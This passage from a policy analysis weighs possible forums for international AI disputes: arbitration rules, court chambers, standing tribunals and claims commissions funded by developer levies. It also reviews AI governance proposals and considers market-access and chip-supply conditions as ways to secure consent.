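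AI rules could copy two of these provisions. Parties who agree to use the space rules for a specific dispute do not have to show that it concerns outer space, which avoids the kind of arguments over definitions that the JAMS rules on AI are likely to cause. The arbitrators can appoint a confidentiality adviser, who reads secret material and answers their questions about it without showing it to them or to the other side. In the inspection case, the adviser could examine the accused state's military records.

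Hardly anyone seems to have used the space rules. *Navigating Disputes Beyond Earth* (Farooqui, Qureshi et al., 2026) reports no publicly known case under them. Space companies have instead taken their disputes to arbitration under general rules such as the ICC's, and AI companies might do the same.

#### A chamber of an existing court

The International Court of Justice can create a chamber for a category of cases without changing its statute. It formed one for environmental disputes in 1993, but no state ever used it, and the Court stopped electing judges to it in 2006. The Court would also have to choose the members of an AI chamber from its own 15 judges, who may know little about AI, and only states could appear before the chamber.

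Other courts can be more open to companies. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has a chamber of 11 judges for disputes about deep-sea mining, and companies with mining contracts can bring cases there. By the end of 2024, the chamber had dealt with one matter, on which it gave an advisory opinion in 2011.

#### A standing tribunal

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea opened in Hamburg in 1996 with 21 judges, elected by the member states for nine-year terms. It had received 33 cases by the end of 2024, or slightly more than one a year. The tribunal's *President Heidar Reports to the Meeting of States Parties to the Convention* (2026) mentions three new cases.

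States created a new court for law of the sea disputes, but a dispute goes to arbitration unless both states have chosen the same court. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), founded in 1899, has administered 14 of the 15 such arbitrations (PCA, 2025). So even after creating the new court, states still took many of these disputes to an older institution.

The Court of Conciliation and Arbitration in Geneva belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Its founding convention took effect in 1994, and more than 30 states joined, including France and Germany but not the United States, Britain or Russia. A member can require another to go through conciliation, which produces only a recommendation, but arbitration needs further consent. No state brought a case in the court's first 30 years.

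Creating a tribunal can also take a long time. Governments have discussed a permanent investment court at UNCITRAL since 2017. By 2025 they had agreed on codes of conduct for arbitrators and judges and on an advisory centre to help poorer states, but not on the court. The EU wants the court, while the United States has been sceptical.

China and its partners moved faster in setting up the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong. More than 30 states signed its convention in May 2025, and the organisation opened that October. It can mediate between states, between companies, or between a state and a foreign investor. States risk little by joining, since a mediator cannot impose a result. The organisation is too new for us to learn much from its caseload.

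#### A claims commission agreed in advance

Governments set up the Iran–United States tribunal and the UN Compensation Commission after the events that caused the losses. The Space Liability Convention provides for a claims commission in advance, but states have never convened one. Farooqui and colleagues point out that only states can bring claims under the convention. It also provides no money to pay victims.

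The international oil pollution funds are a better model. Companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea pay into them, and victims of a spill can claim from them directly. The funds have dealt with more than 150 incidents since 1978. If an AI treaty imposed a 0.1% levy on the revenue of developers that together earn $200 billion a year, it would raise $200 million a year. Two years of payments would cover the $400 million loss in the agent incident case.

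| | Rules and list | Chamber | Standing tribunal | Claims commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Disputes the parties submit | Limited by the parent court's powers | Disputes the treaty covers | Losses the treaty defines |
| Appointment | The parties, with a neutral official as a backup | The court, from its own judges | Usually election by member states | Member states or a neutral official |
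| Private parties | Yes, if both sides agree | Not at the International Court of Justice, but possible elsewhere | Only if the treaty admits them | Yes, if the treaty lets victims file |
| Remedies | Money, declarations, temporary orders | Those of the parent court | Whatever the treaty allows, including urgent orders | Compensation |
| Funding | The parties, case by case | The parent court's budget | Member states, every year | A levy on developers or states |

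### What the AI proposals contain

The most explicit proposal for an AI court comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare et al., 2024) suggests a protocol on AI safety with five institutions: a council to take political decisions, a commission to give scientific advice, an agency to set and monitor standards, a laboratory to develop the riskiest permitted systems, and an "adjudicator" to handle disputes.

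The paper describes the adjudicator in only a few lines. It would decide disputes between states and cases from countries whose law is inadequate, for instance because it lacks suitable liability rules, and would recommend remedies or penalties to the council. This could help the victims in country C, where the courts do not compensate purely financial loss. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not specify whether victims could file a claim themselves, who would appoint the adjudicators, or whether the seller would have to accept their jurisdiction. The council could presumably ignore a recommendation that embarrassed a powerful member.

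*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adopted the agreed safety standards and could enforce them. Participating states would refuse to import goods made using uncertified countries' AI, and could stop selling AI chips to those countries.

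The organisation would set standards, certify countries and, if asked, monitor companies for governments that lack the staff. None of these functions is judicial, but a country that was refused a certificate could lose much of its AI trade, and its government would want to contest the decision. An arbitral panel could check whether the organisation had applied the same published standards to everyone, without deciding which models are safe.

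*Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2026) describes an organisation that would enforce the rules through APIs, the connections that let other software use a model. It would keep a register of approved APIs and could remove any that broke its principles. Bayer wants a rapid-response body that can meet within hours, and mentions a right of appeal but does not specify who would hear the appeal. A company cut off from its customers that quickly would need a hearing within days.

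*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a forum with binding procedures open to governments, companies, researchers and the public. The paper comes from a group convened by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. It does not explain how the forum would obtain consent or choose its members. It cites the WTO and the York-Antwerp Rules as relevant experience, but neither would let an ordinary person bring a claim against a government. Only governments can bring WTO cases, and the York-Antwerp Rules are contract terms that divide certain losses between a ship's owners and the owners of its cargo.

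Most other proposals focus on monitoring. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews plans for a safety agency, a cooperation commission and an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. Scher and colleagues leave disputes mainly to their Executive Council. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog builds on China's July 2025 proposal for a world AI organisation and suggests giving that organisation power to harmonise standards and monitor compliance. The UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI only advise and discuss, as PYMNTS's *UN Creates Two Mechanisms for Global Governance of AI* explains.

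Private companies have gone further, at least for small commercial disputes. In July 2026, a group of 27 companies launched Internet Court, a standard for disputes between AI agents that trade on behalf of people or businesses. According to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), two agents can make a deal, lock up the money and resolve a disagreement within one system. The winner does not have to look for the loser's assets, because the system already holds the money. But a shopkeeper whose payments failed in the agent incident case had no deal with the agent, so the system would hold no money for her.

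### Would a new tribunal work better?

Proponents of a new body argue that existing forums lack expertise, cannot reach the right parties, take too long and issue conflicting decisions. Thomson Reuters' *Law at the speed of innovation* makes part of this argument about American courts, saying that generalist judges with a backlog of cases cannot study every new technology in detail.

#### Expertise

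Many judges and arbitrators know little about AI, but an existing institution can add a list of AI experts in a few months. The hardest questions may also be legal ones, as in *B2C2*. The knowledge of judges on a permanent AI court might become outdated. A judge elected in 2017 for a nine-year term would have been chosen before ChatGPT existed and would serve until 2026, whereas arbitrators can appoint a different expert for each case.

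#### Reach

Existing forums cannot hear many of the most important cases because a party has not consented. A new tribunal would have the same problem, since a state or company that refuses to appear before the International Court of Justice or the ICC can also refuse to join an AI treaty or sign a new arbitration clause.

A treaty could still improve access for private parties. Its members could pass laws requiring every AI company they license to accept the tribunal's jurisdiction over claims by foreign victims. The seller in the agent incident case would then have to answer those claims, even though it never signed a contract with the victims. This would work only if the seller's home country, or a country where it needs a licence, had joined the treaty.

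#### Speed

The best argument for a standing tribunal is that its judges are already in place when a dispute begins. In its first case, in 1997, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took 21 days from receiving the application to order Guinea to release a tanker. It also acted quickly in the *Arctic Sunrise* case.

A permanent panel of three on-call judges could provide most of this speed without a full court. The judges could order a state to preserve its records or admit inspectors, and leave the rest of the case to arbitrators. They would still be too slow to act before the shortest training runs end.

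#### Consistency

Separate tribunals reached different results over India's cancelled satellite contract, as they did over Venture Global's late gas deliveries. A single court interpreting one AI treaty would probably be more consistent, but it could not make differently worded contracts mean the same thing. The tribunals in the satellite case were also applying different treaties.

A new tribunal could also add to the confusion over which forum should hear a dispute. In 2001 Ireland began two arbitrations against Britain over a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, under two different treaties, and asked the law of the sea tribunal for urgent measures. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that Ireland had broken EU law by taking part of the dispute outside the EU. A dispute about AI chips could involve a safety treaty, a trade agreement and an investment treaty, and an AI tribunal could normally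 hear claims under only one of them.

### Few cases, high costs and reluctant states

A new tribunal can go years without a case. ICSID opened in 1966 and received its first case in 1972. It has since registered more than 1,000, because states put offers to arbitrate in thousands of investment treaties. The space rules had no comparable source of cases. An AI tribunal would therefore get few cases unless governments and companies named it in their treaties, licences and contracts.

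If a standing AI tribunal cost $20 million a year and an ordinary arbitration cost $2 million, the tribunal would need to hear ten cases a year to match arbitration's cost per case. If it heard one a year, like the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, each case would cost ten times as much. Courts also have to budget before they know how many cases will come. The International Court of Justice cannot forecast its workload, according to its United Nations budget proposal, and the law of the sea tribunal expected to overspend on judges, pensions and staff in 2026. Cost alone would not justify rejecting a tribunal that might prevent a catastrophe, but it is a good reason to wait until parties have agreed to appear before hiring 15 judges.

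Neither the United States nor China is likely to give a new court broad powers over its AI programme. The United States has not joined the law of the sea convention. China has, but it refused to take part in the Philippines' case over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 award. In May 2026, OpenAI supported a US-led global AI body that would include China (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026). OpenAI's support does not commit the US government, and both countries could join such a body without accepting a court's jurisdiction.

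Both countries accepted binding rulings at the WTO because they wanted the trade rights that came with membership. The United States later blocked appointments to the Appellate Body. A new tribunal could guard against this by keeping judges in office until they are replaced, or by letting a neutral official fill vacancies.

Even if no one blocks appointments, AI companies could gain control of a tribunal, because its list of experts could easily fill up with their former staff and consultants. Trager and colleagues also worry that governments would use an international organisation to learn a rival's technical secrets. Bayer recommends rotating seats, publishing decisions and preventing any single group from having control. A tribunal would also need strict rules on shareholdings and recent employment, although these would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

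### Making market access depend on consent

Some private forums have many cases because people must accept them to take part in something they value. Anyone who registers a .com address has to accept a procedure for disputes with trademark owners. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, has handled more than 70,000 such disputes since 1999. Panels can transfer or cancel the address but cannot award damages, and the loser can still go to court. Bayer proposes a special internet domain for licensed AI services, and registration there could easily require accepting a similar procedure.

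Professional athletes have to accept the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal in Switzerland that receives hundreds of cases a year. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that because the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had no real choice about this, the tribunal owed her the guarantees of a fair trial, which it had violated by refusing her a public hearing. An AI tribunal with compulsory jurisdiction over companies would have to meet similar standards in Europe, which would limit how much of their evidence it could hear in secret.

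#### Market access

The three countries in the agent incident case could require anyone who sells payment agents there to carry insurance and accept a claims commission. Many ports already apply a similar rule to oil tankers, admitting them only with proof of insurance against spills.

Whether the seller accepts the condition depends on how much business it would lose by refusing. Suppose it makes a profit of $20 million a year in each of three countries, and the insurance costs $30 million a year whether one country requires it or all three do. If only one country imposes the condition, the seller will probably leave. If all three do, it keeps $30 million of its $60 million profit by staying. Small countries therefore need to act together. A developer that gives away its model weights, however, may have no local sales to lose.

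#### Chip supply

Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to write AI trade restrictions into domestic law before they can be certified. Enforcement would then be the default, and states would have to act together to stop it. A treaty could also make accepting a tribunal a condition of certification. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a few large markets left, others might follow and the stronger version of the agreement could collapse.

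The draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would deny AI chips to countries that do not join. This would put heavy pressure on countries that depend on imports, but much less on those that make their own chips. It could hardly force the United States to accept a tribunal, since American companies design the chips. The United States would more likely agree to narrow arbitration with its buyers over missing chips and refunds.

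Trade law limits how far states can use import bans to press other countries to accept the tribunal. In 1998, the WTO ruled that the United States had unfairly applied a shrimp import ban meant to protect sea turtles. In 2001, it accepted a more flexible version that recognised other countries' own ways of protecting turtles. Similar reasoning might allow a ban on unsafe AI products, but it would be harder to defend a ban on AI products from a country that met every safety standard and refused only to accept the tribunal.

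The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects governments to adapt existing institutions for AI more often than they build new ones. Adapting an existing institution would be sensible for a tribunal. Governments could put arbitration clauses in chip agreements and AI licences, send the disputes to the Permanent Court of Arbitration under special rules, and keep three judges on call for urgent orders. A treaty could provide for a full court to be elected if, say, more than ten cases a year arrived for three years in a row.
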